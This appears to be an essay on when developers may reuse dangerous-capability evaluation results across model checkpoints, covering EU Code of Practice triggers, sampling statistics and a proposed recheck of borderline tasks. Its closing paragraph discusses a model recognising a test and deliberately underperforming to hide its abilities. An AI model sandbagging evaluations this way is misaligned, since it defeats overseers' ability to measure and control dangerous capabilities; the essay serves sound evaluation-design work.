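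- The developer knows of no other difference that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

A model that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. In a talk on *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gave the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has little left to do for them.

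None of these triggers works item by item. The EU code comes closest, because a fall on one benchmark can't offset a rise on another. Within a benchmark, gains and losses still cancel, so a model with 50 of each would meet the score condition. A developer who knew about a dangerous gain would have to consider it under the third condition, but the code doesn't require anyone to look for one.

Regulators would also struggle to find such a gain themselves. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If two versions each take a 100-item test and the developer samples five items at random from each run, the samples will share only 0.25 items on average. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need to ask for the same items from both versions to compare them item by item.

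### How well does the case for reuse hold up?

Reuse is easiest to defend if dangerous abilities rise and fall with general ability. The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash fit that pattern. Google DeepMind lists 20 capability scores for both it and its predecessor, and 18 of them rose, including all three for biology. The other two, both for reading charts, fell by 0.7 points.

Two models with nearly the same general score can differ on a danger test even if general and danger scores are closely correlated. Suppose scores on a danger test have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and a correlation of 0.95 with general scores. For two models with identical general scores, the difference in danger scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, or more than four tasks on a suite of 50. Checkpoints from the same training run should differ less than that, but the Gemini 3 Pro report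 doesn't show how much less.

Spot checks help, but random ones miss a lot. If an updated model can complete three tasks it previously failed in a suite of 50, and testers recheck ten tasks at random, they have about a 50% chance of missing all three.

Safety margins are a better argument for reuse. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the critical levels, which allows for some improvement between tests. This margin protects well against a general rise in ability, but less well against a single gain that supplies the last missing step of an attack.

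Reuse therefore seems reasonable for a model that is well below a dangerous level and hard to justify for one that has already triggered an alert. Google DeepMind partly followed this pattern with Gemini 3 Pro. The model was above the alert threshold for hacking, and the company ran the hacking challenges on the final version. The model was below the threshold for weapons, and there the company relied mainly on tests of the earlier checkpoint.

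### Rechecking borderline tasks

Developers could get better evidence with few runs by testing every checkpoint on a fixed set of borderline tasks. After a full assessment, testers might choose 30 tasks that the model solved only rarely or failed at the last stage, giving priority to any that would complete an attack. They would then run each task 20 times on each new checkpoint, using the tools and reasoning effort planned for release. This would take 600 runs per checkpoint, compared with 22,500 for a full suite of 300 tasks with 75 attempts each.

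Suppose the testers count a task as gained if the new checkpoint solves it at least five times in 20. For a task that the old checkpoint solved 5% of the time, the chances are:

| New solve probability | Chance of counting as a gain |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.3% |
| 15% | 17% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 50% | 99% |

The testers should also rerun the old checkpoint and count its apparent gains in the same way. Because the starting probabilities are only estimates, they need this count to know how many gains to expect from chance alone. If a task's true solve probability was 10% all along, it would count as a gain 4% of the time. If the old checkpoint shows one gain and the new one shows six, roughly five of the six are probably real. Experts can then read the transcripts and decide whether any newly solved task matters enough to require a full assessment.

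Rane's study of converted image classifiers suggests this could work, since 200 close calls were enough to flag every conversion that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. Zhang and colleagues' findings are less encouraging, because a model's uncertainty about an item only weakly predicted how much its results on that item would change.

A recheck with no gains wouldn't prove that a new checkpoint is safe. New training can teach a model to do a task that the old checkpoint never came close to solving, and the borderline set wouldn't include that task. Adding some tasks that the old checkpoint always failed would help, but only if the improvement is large. If a task's solve probability rises from zero to 1%, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one success.

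The method also can't replace tests that depend on people. Expert testers triggered the weapons alert for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and automated tasks might not have. The method also can't detect dangerous skills that the original suite didn't cover.

Developers would need to replace the set after each full assessment, because tasks that were borderline for one model become easy for later ones. They would also have to keep the tasks out of training and avoid using them to choose checkpoints, or low scores would stop being good evidence of low ability.

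A model might also recognise the test and fail on purpose. Google DeepMind found transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but found no case of deliberate underperformance. A model that hid its abilities could appear safe in both the recheck and the full assessment.
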